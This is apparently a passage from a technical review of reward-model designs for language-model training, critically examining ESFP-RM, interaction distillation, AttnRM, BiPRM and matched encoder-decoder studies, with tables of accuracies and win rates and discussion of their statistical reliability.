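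$$r(x,y) = \max\big(P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, e_{\text{yes}}),\; P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, e_{\text{no}})\big)$$

If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.40, the reward is 0.85.

ESFP-RM reads its score from a masked-token layer, as TinyRM does, but places the blank before the explanation. A decoder would need the explanation first, because a causal mask prevents the blank from attending to later tokens. BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, and an explanation takes up about 100 of them, which leaves around 400 for the conversation and the response.

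The encoder can be used as it is or fine-tuned on labeled responses. In fine-tuning, each response appears with both explanations and the same true label. Misleading explanations are then as common as fair ones, so the encoder can't lower its loss just by following the explanation. However, Ning and colleagues report that fine-tuning adds relatively little, and they call the version behind their main reinforcement learning results "untrained". That version would not have learned to resist misleading explanations.

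### Taking the higher of two probabilities

Taking the maximum of the two probabilities raises scores. Suppose both are noisy estimates, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each averages 0.5, but the higher of the two averages 0.57. This increase would do no harm if it were the same for every response, but it depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which varies.

A bigger drawback is that objections tend to drop out. An explanation of why the answer is wrong will normally lower the probability of "Yes", so the maximum usually comes from the favorable explanation. Here is an example with a good and a bad response:

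| | "Yes" after favorable explanation | "Yes" after unfavorable explanation | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Bad response | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The unfavorable explanation exposes the bad response, but the maximum ignores it, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10.

Earlier methods compared answers supported by different explanations. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues had a T5 model write one explanation for each possible answer, scored each answer together with its own explanation, and divided each score by the sum of the scores. Applied to the table, this would compare "Yes" after the favorable explanation with "No" after the unfavorable one. The good response would get 0.90/(0.90 + 0.40) = 0.69 and the bad one 0.80/(0.80 + 0.90) = 0.47. FLamE (2023), a baseline in *Explanation-aware Soft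 Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning* (2023), also writes explanations for each label and picks the label with the highest logit. Ning and colleagues don't compare taking the maximum with either rule or with a simple average.

Still, the encoder can give a response a low score even when OPT's explanation praises it. In one worked example, a response on a sensitive subject scores only 0.32 after such an explanation, so the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.32.

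### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Ning and colleagues compared decoders and encoders, each with and without explanations, on two test sets that they describe as outside the models' training distribution. RMB has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP is a collection of human preferences between answers to questions in 18 subject areas. They also used two kinds of preference-trained decoder as further baselines, one of which is in the table.

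| Reward model | Base model | RMB helpful | RMB harmless | SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 66.1 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
| Generative | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 64.4 | 51.9 | 56.5 |
| Generative | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 | 65.2 | 52.1 | 56.2 |
| Generative, with explanation | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 68.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
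| Generative, with explanation | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.9 | 67.1 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Encoder alone | BERT-large | 45.8 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Encoder alone | DeBERTa-large | 52.6 | 60.1 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| ESFP-RM | BERT-large | 59.1 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| ESFP-RM | DeBERTa-large | 61.4 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 61.1 |

Explanations raise DeBERTa's average by 6.6 points and BERT's by 9.8, but they raise the decoders' averages by only 1.2 to 1.5. The encoders' largest lead over the decoders is on the helpful part of RMB. On SHP, every model scores within 4 points of random guessing. The paper's text describes ESFP-RM as the most accurate on all three tests, but the DeBERTa version scores lower than the Qwen Bradley-Terry model on SHP.

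The decoders' scores are low for models of this size. Llama 3.1 8B is also the base of the best Skywork-V2 model, so the score of 57.6 probably has more to do with how this Bradley-Terry model was trained than with what such a decoder can do. Ning and colleagues give neither the training details nor the prompts for their baselines. An untuned prompt could easily lower a generative model's score by the 3 points that separate it from ESFP-RM.

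### Results after reinforcement learning

The team also used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of two baselines: a policy that had only supervised training, and a policy trained by PPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The results are averages over eight rounds of 100 samples.

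The reported win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, so ties don't count. Against the PPO opponent on helpfulness, the policy trained with DeBERTa-based ESFP-RM won 33 comparisons in 100, tied 46 and lost 21. That gives 33/54, or 61.1%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 56%. For matches against the PPO opponent, the table gives both figures, with the one that counts ties in parentheses.

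| Reward model | Base model | Helpful | Harmless | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 (51.5) | 52.2 (51.0) | 73.1 (68.0) |
| Generative, with explanation | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 (52.0) | 60.0 (54.5) | 69.5 (68.5) |
| Generative, with explanation | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4 (53.0) | 59.2 (54.5) | 70.9 (68.0) |
| Encoder alone | DeBERTa-large | 41.3 (46.0) | 46.3 (48.5) | 64.2 (61.5) |
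| ESFP-RM | BERT-large | 55.1 (52.5) | 58.5 (54.5) | 70.3 (68.5) |
| ESFP-RM | DeBERTa-large | 61.1 (56.0) | 61.2 (55.5) | 70.4 (70.0) |

The DeBERTa version leads in both dialogue tasks. In summarization, the plain generative model has the higher reported win rate, but ESFP-RM is ahead if ties count as half a win. The BERT version performs about as well as the generative models that write explanations.

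The treatment of ties also matters in the other direction. Against the supervised policy on harmlessness, ESFP-RM with DeBERTa has the highest reported win rate, 79.7%, from 47 wins, 41 ties and 12 losses. (The paper's text attributes the 79.7% to BERT, whose result in the table is 77.3%.) The Llama model with explanations has a win rate of 75.3%, from 58 wins, 23 ties and 19 losses. If ties count as half a win, Llama leads ESFP-RM by 69.5% to 67.5%.

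Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. Even if the eight rounds used 800 different questions, each win rate on helpfulness would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. ESFP-RM's largest lead over the best generative model in either dialogue task is 5.8 points, on helpfulness, which is less than two standard errors of the difference. These standard errors don't include the variation between reinforcement learning runs, which can be considerable.

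The Bradley-Terry opponent was also weak, at least in summarization, where every policy beat it by a wide margin. Even the policies trained with an encoder alone did so, although the encoder had done little better than chance on the unfamiliar data.

### Whether masked models understand better

Ning and colleagues conclude that masked language models, once given explanations, are better than decoders at comprehension. Their main evidence is a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one example from the e-SNLI dataset, a woman has "a very big grin", and the model must decide whether it follows that she is very happy.

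| Base model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 63.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.7 | 78.1 |
| BERT | 51.8 | 90.2 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 92.3 |

Without explanations, both encoders do worse than both decoders. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* that models like BERT can exceed human accuracy on popular datasets of this kind, so these low scores don't show the limits of encoders.

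The jump of more than 30 points with explanations probably comes partly from leakage. The explanation for the example is "a grin suggests happiness", which nearly gives away the answer. Hase and colleagues found that a T5 model could identify the label about 97% of the time from the human explanations in e-SNLI, without seeing the two sentences. If the encoders in this test received those explanations, they needed very little comprehension to reach 92%. Ning and colleagues don't make clear who wrote the explanations, or whether the decoders received the same ones or had to write their own.

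Explanations can help an encoder even when the language model writing them is told not to reveal or hint at the label. Dhaini and colleagues trained four encoders, including ModernBERT, on 840 e-SNLI examples with explanations that several language models wrote under this instruction. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points on average. Human explanations raised it by 29, as we would expect if they reveal more about the label.

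Leakage is a weaker objection to ESFP-RM's results as a reward model. OPT isn't given the true label and writes both a favorable and an unfavorable explanation for every response. The words "helpful" and "unhelpful" show whether an explanation is favorable, but not which response is better. That signal must come from the response itself or from the content of the explanations. For instance, OPT may write a more convincing defense when the response is good, in which case some of the judgment would come from the decoder.

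Ning and colleagues also report a strong correlation between a model's confidence in inference and its confidence in choosing preferences (R² of 0.85 to 0.90). But they measured both on the same 800 e-SNLI examples and defined "entailment" as the preferred answer. This makes the two tasks the same question in different words, so the correlation provides little evidence about human preferences between chat responses.

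Encoders do worst in the reward-model comparison without explanations, which comes closest to isolating the encoder's effect. On unfamiliar data, DeBERTa is about 2 points behind the generative decoders and BERT about 6. That is respectable for models with roughly a twentieth of the parameters, but it doesn't suggest that they comprehend better. When explanations are added, ESFP-RM differs in more than its encoder, because it uses a second model to write them, bases them on assumed labels, and takes the higher of two scores. The paper doesn't test Llama with the same two explanations from OPT and the same scoring rule, which would show how much the encoder contributes.

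Ning and colleagues tried OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters as the decoder that writes ESFP-RM's explanations. Accuracy rose with the quality of the explanations at first but soon leveled off, so a fairly small decoder may be enough. They don't state which decoder size they used for the main results, so it is unclear whether the whole system is smaller than the 7B and 8B decoders it outperforms.

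## Interaction distillation: does one-way attention cause scoring errors?

Interaction distillation is a training method in which an encoder influences how a decoder reward model distributes its attention. ESFP-RM needs its encoder for every score, whereas here the developer can discard the encoder after training. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, proposed it as a remedy for "attention hacking", meaning scoring errors that come from attention to the wrong parts of the text. (This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the errors can occur without a policy exploiting them.)

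Zang blames two features of the standard design. The causal mask supposedly makes the model rely too much on tokens near the end of the text. The model also processes the chosen and rejected responses in separate passes, so the tokens of one can't attend to those of the other. The diagram shows both gaps for two texts of three tokens each. An x marks attention the decoder can use, an o marks attention the mask blocks, and a dash marks attention missing because the passes are separate.

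```
               chosen       rejected
               c1 c2 c3     r1 r2 r3
chosen    c1   x  o  o      -  -  -
          c2   x  x  o      -  -  -
          c3   x  x  x      -  -  -
rejected  r1   -  -  -      x  o  o
          r2   -  -  -      x  x  o
          r3   -  -  -      x  x  x
```

The decoder has 12 of the 36 cells. An encoder that takes both texts as one input has them all.

### Zang's diagnostics

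To support the first claim, Zang trained a standard reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and divided each test text into ten equal parts. The model's cumulative attention grew steadily across the parts when it judged correctly, but jumped in the later parts when it judged wrongly. Zang also hid progressively more of each text, starting from the beginning. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the text was hidden.

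The second claim depends on a single example. A customer asks why order #123 hasn't arrived. The chosen response apologizes and promises expedited processing, while the rejected one calls the problem "beyond our control" and tells the customer to wait. Zang compared a reward model that ranked the two responses correctly with one that didn't. In the model that ranked them correctly, attention values between conflicting words such as "expedited" and "wait" were large and negative, while in the other model the values hardly differed.

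Attention weights are never negative, so these values must be on some other scale. Both models also seem to be standard models that process each response separately. If so, the successful model ranked the pair correctly without any attention between the responses, so the example hardly suggests that a lack of such attention causes errors.

### Matching the encoder's attention

The teacher is an encoder, DeBERTa-large, which Zang first trained on natural language inference with the SNLI dataset. It receives the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response as one input. The student is a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

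Each attention layer computes a query and a key from every token's vector. The weight that one token gives another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second's key:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of each vector. During training, the code also matches all the student's queries with all its keys, ignoring the mask and the separation between the responses. The result is a simulated attention map with every cell filled in. An added loss then pulls this map towards the teacher's:

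$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a,b\,\in\,\{c,r\}} \frac{1}{l_a}\,\big\lVert A_{a\to b} - A^{\text{sim}}_{a\to b}\big\rVert_2$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the chosen and rejected texts, $l_a$ is the length of text $a$, and $A_{a\to b}$ is the block of the map in which tokens of $a$ attend to tokens of $b$. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and $\eta$ is the weight of the second. Values of $\eta$ from 0.8 to 1 worked best, and matching only the last layer of the two models worked better than matching more layers.

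With the formula as written, the student can't match the teacher exactly. Each teacher token spreads a total weight of 1 over both texts, while the student's formula applies a separate softmax to each block, so each student token spreads a weight of 1 over each text. Training can still push the student towards the teacher's pattern, but the loss can't reach zero.

Running the teacher adds about 5% to training time per batch and 3% to memory use. The finished model scores each response separately, using the causal mask and no teacher, so scoring takes the same amount of compute as it would without distillation.

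### Win rates after reinforcement learning

Zang used PPO to train one policy with the new reward model and others with competing ones. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers in five rounds of 100 samples. The reported win rate leaves out ties, as in the ESFP-RM results, so the last column also gives the win rate with each tie counted as half a win. InfoRM, the strongest competitor, restricts how much information about the text reaches the score to filter out irrelevant features.

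| Opponent's reward model | Task | Win / tie / loss | Win rate | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 37 / 39 / 24 | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Standard | Harmless | 42 / 36 / 22 | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Summaries | 49 / 21 / 30 | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| InfoRM | Helpful | 25 / 56 / 19 | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| InfoRM | Harmless | 38 / 34 / 28 | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| InfoRM | Summaries | 39 / 26 / 35 | 52.7% | 52.0% |

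The advantage over the standard model is too large to be sampling noise in the comparisons. The advantage over InfoRM is less certain. Zang reports that all differences are statistically significant, but in summarization the policy won about 195 of 500 comparisons and lost 175, a gap of only one standard error. Neither calculation accounts for variation between reinforcement learning runs.

On benchmark pairs unlike the training data, the method raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 69.9%, with the largest gain in reasoning (61.4% to 67.2%). InfoRM reached 68.6%.

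### Why the gains don't implicate the mask

The trained reward model still has both supposed defects, since its early tokens can't attend to later ones and it has no access to the other response. Its better results therefore can't come from using the missing attention during scoring. They show that a causal model that processes each response in a separate pass can do better than the standard one.

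The score depends on the last token's vector after the last layer. In that layer, only the bottom row of each text's attention map contributes to the score, and the causal mask blocks nothing in that row. The loss can therefore affect the score in two ways with the mask in place. It can change the bottom row directly, by moving the last token's attention from one part of the text to another. It can also affect the score indirectly, because all the rows share weights and depend on the layers below.

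Zang also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The figures are win rates against the standard reward model, without ties.

| Version | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Teacher without SNLI training | 54.1% | 61.3% |
| No matching between responses | 58.4% | 63.0% |
| No matching within a response | 52.5% | 57.2% |

Attention within each text evidently matters more than attention between the two. But the teacher without SNLI training is a problem for the main claim, because it also has full two-way attention and gave much smaller gains. What the teacher had learned to attend to clearly mattered. Replacing DeBERTa with BERT made almost no difference, as long as BERT also had the SNLI training.

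Zang didn't try a causal decoder trained on SNLI as the teacher. If that teacher worked equally well, two-way attention would be unnecessary. Random attention maps would be another useful control, because any extra loss of this kind might reduce overfitting.

Skywork's results make it hard to accept Zang's conclusion that faulty attention is a more fundamental limitation than noisy data. Interaction distillation raised the average score across RewardBench's four sections from 68.9 to 73.1, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 96.4 with a causal mask and separate passes. Skywork's model starts from a newer, chat-tuned Llama, but much of the gap probably comes from its training data, since HH-RLHF contains little of the mathematics and code that RewardBench tests.

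### Whether causal attention favors late tokens

A causal mask blocks each token from attending to later tokens, and the last token can attend to the entire text. Zang mistakenly attributes the late jumps in attention to the mask preventing interaction with preceding tokens. If every token in a five-token text divided its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, the first would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 in total, and the last only 0.2. So if the mask alone favors any tokens, it favors early ones.

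The result of the hidden-text experiment has a simpler explanation. The two dialogues in an HH-RLHF pair largely share their opening turns and differ in the final reply. If that reply takes up the last fifth of the text, hiding the first 80% removes only the opening turns and leaves both replies complete. Even a perfect judge might lose little accuracy until parts of the replies are hidden too. Running the same test on an encoder reward model trained on the same pairs would show whether one-way attention affects the accuracy curve, but Zang doesn't report such a test.

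Comparing attention in correct and incorrect judgments is also inconclusive, because the pairs that the model gets wrong may differ in other ways, such as having longer or more similar replies.

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a vector computed from that token, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. By the later layers, a token near the end may also carry information from the beginning, so the model can use the earlier text indirectly by attending to that token.

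*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a quite different pattern in a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HH-RLHF. Depending on the layer, 33% to 49% of the attention went to the marker at the start of the text, 27% to 40% to the marker between the prompt and the response, and only 6% to 20% to the response itself. Attention weights must add up to 1, and language models often put the surplus on tokens like these markers, which have little meaning of their own.

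### Prompts that reward models neglect

Dou and colleagues focus on the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, rather than on late tokens in general. They removed increasing amounts of the prompt, starting from its beginning, but always kept the whole response. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full prompt, 71.9% with half of it removed, 68.5% with 90% removed and 61.8% with 97% removed.

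They interpret the small drop in accuracy at 90% as a sign that the model relies mainly on the response. But losing the next 7% of the prompt lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as losing the first 90%, so the model does use the end of the prompt, where the user's latest question usually is. Dou and colleagues also found that most of the information relevant to judging the response is near the end.

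Their case studies are better evidence of neglect. They edited prompts so that a good response no longer fitted, but the reward stayed high. In one example, it rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

The proposed remedy, AttnRM, keeps the causal decoder. It splits each prompt into segments of equal length, and a language model marks the ones that matter for judging the response. Two extra loss terms then increase the attention that the closing marker gives to these segments and spread it evenly over their tokens, so the model can't satisfy the loss by attending to only a few.

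Excluding ties, policies trained with AttnRM beat those trained with a standard reward model in 63% of comparisons on helpfulness, 64% on harmlessness and 68% on summaries (58%, 58% and 66.5% if ties count as half a win). Average accuracy on unfamiliar preference data rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. AttnRM achieved these gains without an encoder or any two-way attention, and they are about as large as those of interaction distillation, although the experiments are separate and not strictly comparable. Some of the improvement probably comes from using GPT-4o to mark the relevant segments of the prompt. The win rate on familiar prompts was 63.8% with GPT-4o's markings and 57.5% when the method treated the whole prompt as relevant.

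The training objective offers an explanation for the neglect that has nothing to do with the mask. Suppose a score has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The first part of the reward depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The second covers qualities that make a response better whatever the prompt, such as politeness, and the third covers how well the response fits the prompt. If the second part is enough to rank most of the training pairs, training does little to teach the model the third. An encoder trained on the same pairs would have the same problem.

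Several of the same researchers later adopted an explanation of this kind. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the neglect to training pairs in which quality depends only weakly on the prompt, and adds a loss term that keeps the reward sensitive to the prompt for a given response. The earlier *RRM* (2024), unrelated to the RRM-32B model mentioned above, changes the data instead. It adds responses from other prompts to the training pairs to balance such general features between the chosen and rejected sides.

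Swapping the prompt is a more direct test of neglect than measuring attention. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescores each response under wrong prompts and measures how far its score falls. But an unrelated prompt is easy to detect, so a reward model could pass this test and still miss a small but decisive change like those made by Dou and colleagues.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on math problems, deleting the question generally changed the reward less than deleting other parts of the input. This may be partly because worked solutions often repeat the important facts from the question.

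### Reading the reasoning steps in reverse

The causal mask has a more definite effect on process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole. A decoder computes the score of step 2 from the question and the first two steps, so nothing in step 4 can change it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, get around this without altering the mask. Their system, BiPRM, processes the solution twice, once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed. The words within each step stay in order. In the reversed version, step 2 comes after steps 3, 4 and so on, so its score can draw on them. A small network then combines the two scores:

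$$r_t = g_t\, r_t^{\text{forward}} + (1-g_t)\, r_t^{\text{reverse}}$$

The weight $g_t$, between 0 and 1, depends on the vectors from both passes. A solution's score is its lowest step score, because one serious error can invalidate the whole solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested BiPRM on mathematics with base models of 1, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In 54 settings where the reward model chose the best of several solutions, accuracy improved by an average of 10.6% relative to the forward model, or 3 to 4 percentage points. In 12 tests of finding the first wrong step, the average relative gain was 37.7%, but the average F1 score rose only from 24.6 to 30.2. One test, where the score rose from 13.3 to 32.9, accounts for a third of the relative gain.

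Two passes also use twice the computation, which could help by itself. A control for this averages two forward models trained with different random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 12 settings that include this control, all with the 1.5-billion-parameter base model.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One forward model | 46.9 |
| Two forward models, averaged | 47.7 |
| Forward and reverse, averaged | 49.8 |
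| Forward and reverse, learned weights (BiPRM) | 50.9 |

Extra computation alone explains about 1 of the 4 points. The reversed order adds 2 more, and the learned weights add the last. Some of the benefit of reversal could come simply from combining two models that make different mistakes. But the reverse model was more accurate on early steps and the forward model on the last ones, and BiPRM learned to weight them accordingly, as we would expect if access to the rest of the solution helps.

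One of the paper's examples is less convincing. A solution correctly computes the start of a sequence as 1, 3, 7, 15 and then proposes the formula 2n − 1. The forward model scores this step 1.00, while the reverse model scores it 0.29. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of reading backwards, but the formula gives 5 for the third term, so the first two steps already contain the contradiction. The forward model also scores the final step 0.99, even though its input by then includes the whole solution.

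Running the two passes in parallel added only 5% to the time per solution, although the doubled computation still matters on a busy server. The results don't transfer directly to ordinary reward models, because BiPRM helps most with early steps, whose forward scores can't depend on what follows. An ordinary decoder reward model takes its one score from the last token, which can attend to the whole sequence. Experiments that change the attention mask itself test more directly whether one-way attention makes such a model less accurate.

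## Comparisons of one-way and two-way attention on the same data

The cleanest test of the causal mask would be to train two reward models on the same preference pairs from the same starting weights, one with the mask and one without. The closest available experiments test models on text classification or typed decisions rather than preference scoring. In a typed decision, a model answers a question about a text by assigning a probability to each of a few fixed options.

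### Ettin's matched encoders and decoders

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and named the suite Ettin. The two models in each pair have the same layers and training texts, and differ only in the attention mask and the objective that goes with it. The encoder predicts hidden tokens, which make up 30% of the text for most of the training, and the decoder predicts the next token. Five of the pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The largest pair was trained on only a third as many because the team didn't have enough computing time.

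The suite's encoders and decoders both compare well with outside models, though their shared training recipe is derived from ModernBERT's and could favor the encoders. The 150-million-parameter encoder averages 88.9 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 88.4 for ModernBERT. The largest decoder averages 59.0 on ten tests of the kind used for generative models, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

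The main classification test is MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The team also converted each finished decoder into an encoder, and each encoder into a decoder, by training it further with the other type's objective, for 50 billion tokens at most sizes. The table gives the accuracy of all four versions after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder turned encoder | Encoder turned decoder |
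|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder beats its matched decoder at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Weller and colleagues emphasize that the 400M encoder beats the 1B decoder, but the 1B decoder had less training. The 150M encoder also beats the 400M decoder, which is a fairer comparison because both were trained on the same data. At the two smallest sizes, the encoder scores lower than the next larger decoder.

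The converted models are more informative about the attention mask. Converting a decoder into an encoder gives it two-way attention but barely changes its accuracy, which falls at the two largest sizes. Converting an encoder into a decoder removes two-way attention, but the resulting model still beats both the ordinary decoder and the decoder given two-way attention at all six sizes. Most of the encoder's advantage over the decoder on this task seems to come from long pretraining on filling in blanks, and less from two-way attention during classification. This counts against Zang's view that the mask itself holds decoder reward models back.

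The pattern is different on MS MARCO, a retrieval benchmark where a model has to find the passages that answer a search query. The 400M encoder scores 42.2 and the decoder 39.9. The decoder converted to an encoder scores 41.4, closing about two thirds of the gap, and the encoder converted to a decoder scores 39.7. The mask and objective a model was trained with last therefore matter more here than the ones it started with. One possible reason for the difference is that retrieval models usually represent the query and the passage as separate vectors, so each vector has to summarize its text before the two are compared. An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and response together and outputs one judgment, which makes its task closer to MNLI.

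Masked pretraining hurt performance when the model had to write. The team tested the two 1B models with causal attention on harder benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the decoder converted from an encoder scored 37.0, while the ordinary decoder scored 27.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the converted model scored 18.9 and the ordinary decoder scored 32.0. If this pattern carried over to reward models, masked pretraining might help one that only outputs a score and hurt one that writes a critique first.

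The objective also affects bias. Weller and colleagues had the models predict pronouns in sentences about people in various occupations. Encoders and decoders both leaned towards male pronouns, but the encoders chose gender-neutral ones more often. The measurements weren't quite the same, though, because the encoders filled in a blank, while for the decoders the team compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Christian and colleagues traced value biases in reward models back to the base model, and Ettin suggests that such biases can differ even between base models trained on identical texts.

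### Masked and causal pretraining with the same final mask

Ettin changes the mask and the objective together, but Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) held the final mask fixed in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens of English web text. Some models learned to fill in blanks, some learned to predict the next token, and some did one and then the other. The team then fine-tuned every model with two-way attention, repeating each run with five random seeds.

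Masked pretraining generally performed better than causal pretraining. The difference was largest in question answering, and in classification it grew with model size. Causal pretraining did as well or better at labeling individual words, such as names of people and places. The team suggests this kind of labeling depends less on the wider context.

Causal models led early in training, for roughly the first 10,000 steps (about 24 billion tokens) in classification and question answering and about 20,000 steps in retrieval. Combining the two training objectives worked best. Models that spent the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on filling in blanks beat models trained only on filling in blanks at all three training lengths the team tried.

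The team then gave a finished causal model and a finished masked model 22,000 more steps of masked training each. Afterward, the causal model did better than the masked one at classification and about as well at question answering and retrieval. The team concludes that starting from a public decoder is currently the best way to build a strong encoder.

This result may be compatible with Ettin's, though the two seem to conflict, since Ettin's converted decoders stayed well behind encoders on MNLI. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They argue that next-token prediction learns from every token, so a causal start helps when training is short, but the advantage has worn off by 2 trillion tokens. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in the share of training that was masked. The 22,000 extra steps amount to 52 billion tokens, almost the same as Ettin's 50 billion.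 They make up a third of the total after 100 billion tokens of causal training, while Ettin's make up about 2% after 2 trillion. Conversion may therefore work when the model gets enough masked training relative to its earlier causal training. A developer who starts from a public chat decoder, trained on trillions of tokens, is much closer to Ettin's case.

### Removing the mask in StartLux-Decision

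*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct experiment on the attention mask, using a family of typed-decision models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The input is a text, then a question about it, then the options, each labeled with a letter. The model computes its probabilities from the logits of those letters at the last position, much as TinyRM computes them at a blank.

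Suppose the text is a customer's message and the question is whether the customer wants a refund. The message's tokens can attend to the question only with two-way attention. Attending to the question lets the network pick out the relevant details from the start.

The team trained two versions of the model at each of five sizes, starting both from the same checkpoint and using the same data. One version kept the causal mask, and the other used two-way attention in its full-attention layers. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 use linear attention, which processes the text in order and carries a running summary forward. These layers stayed causal in both versions.

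Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect on the Decision Index, which combines benchmark scores from five domains and corrects them for guessing. Two-way attention raised the score at four of the five sizes, by up to 2.4 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Gains at four sizes are weak evidence by themselves, since a change with no real effect would raise the score at four or more of five sizes about 19% of the time. The largest gain is more convincing, because it is over three times the largest seed variation.

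However, the team also used the public part of the index, which produced these scores, to guide its choices of training data, attention mask and averaged models. Reporting both masks at every size makes this less of a problem, but the data recipe could still favor the two-way models if the team chose it partly based on their scores.

The team also tried a narrower training mixture, and two-way attention added 3.0 points on 16 tasks from families absent from that mixture. Adding training examples about ratings, safety, preferences and logic transferred much less, raising accuracy by 8.6 points on 18 tasks of those kinds but by only 0.3 on other tasks. These results are the best sign that two-way attention does more than help a model fit familiar benchmarks. They don't quite test unseen kinds of task, though, because the 16 tasks' families were absent only from the second stage of training.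 The first stage had covered a wide range of tasks, including preference judgments.

The difference appears much larger on DecisionPivot, a benchmark the team built and did not use to choose the models. It consists mostly of pairs of questions that differ in one decisive detail, and the model must answer both correctly. The released 9B model with two-way attention scores 47.5%, while its causal counterpart scores 22.3% when it has to answer without reasoning first. But the causal model also had further training in how to reason, and the two-way model is an average of four separate runs. Either could account for part of the 25-point gap, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the mask.

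### When removing the mask makes things worse

Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, got the opposite result on the same kind of task. Rastogi fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder, on 15 public datasets and tested it on those and five others. Rastogi tested both one-way and two-way attention with four ways of reading out the question and the options, using either the last token of each or an average over its tokens. Two-way attention lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.0 points on the 15 training datasets and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on the other five, where calibration also got worse.

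The averaging readouts make this more surprising, since an average over tokens should benefit most when every token can attend to the whole text. The most likely explanation is that removing the causal mask disrupts a network whose weights were trained with it, because every vector changes. Every layer of Qwen3-0.6B uses full attention, so removing the mask affects all of them, and Rastogi trained only a rank-32 LoRA correction for two passes over the data. StartLux-Decision changed a quarter of the layers in the models whose layer counts the team gives, and the network had about 1.7 million examples in that stage to adapt to the change.

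*Learn Before Represent* (2026), a study of text embeddings, points to the same conclusion. It first trains a decoder to compress information into a few special tokens, then trains it to give related texts similar embeddings. Keeping the causal mask in the second step gave better results than removing it. The paper's explanation is that removing the mask breaks the compression learned in the first step.

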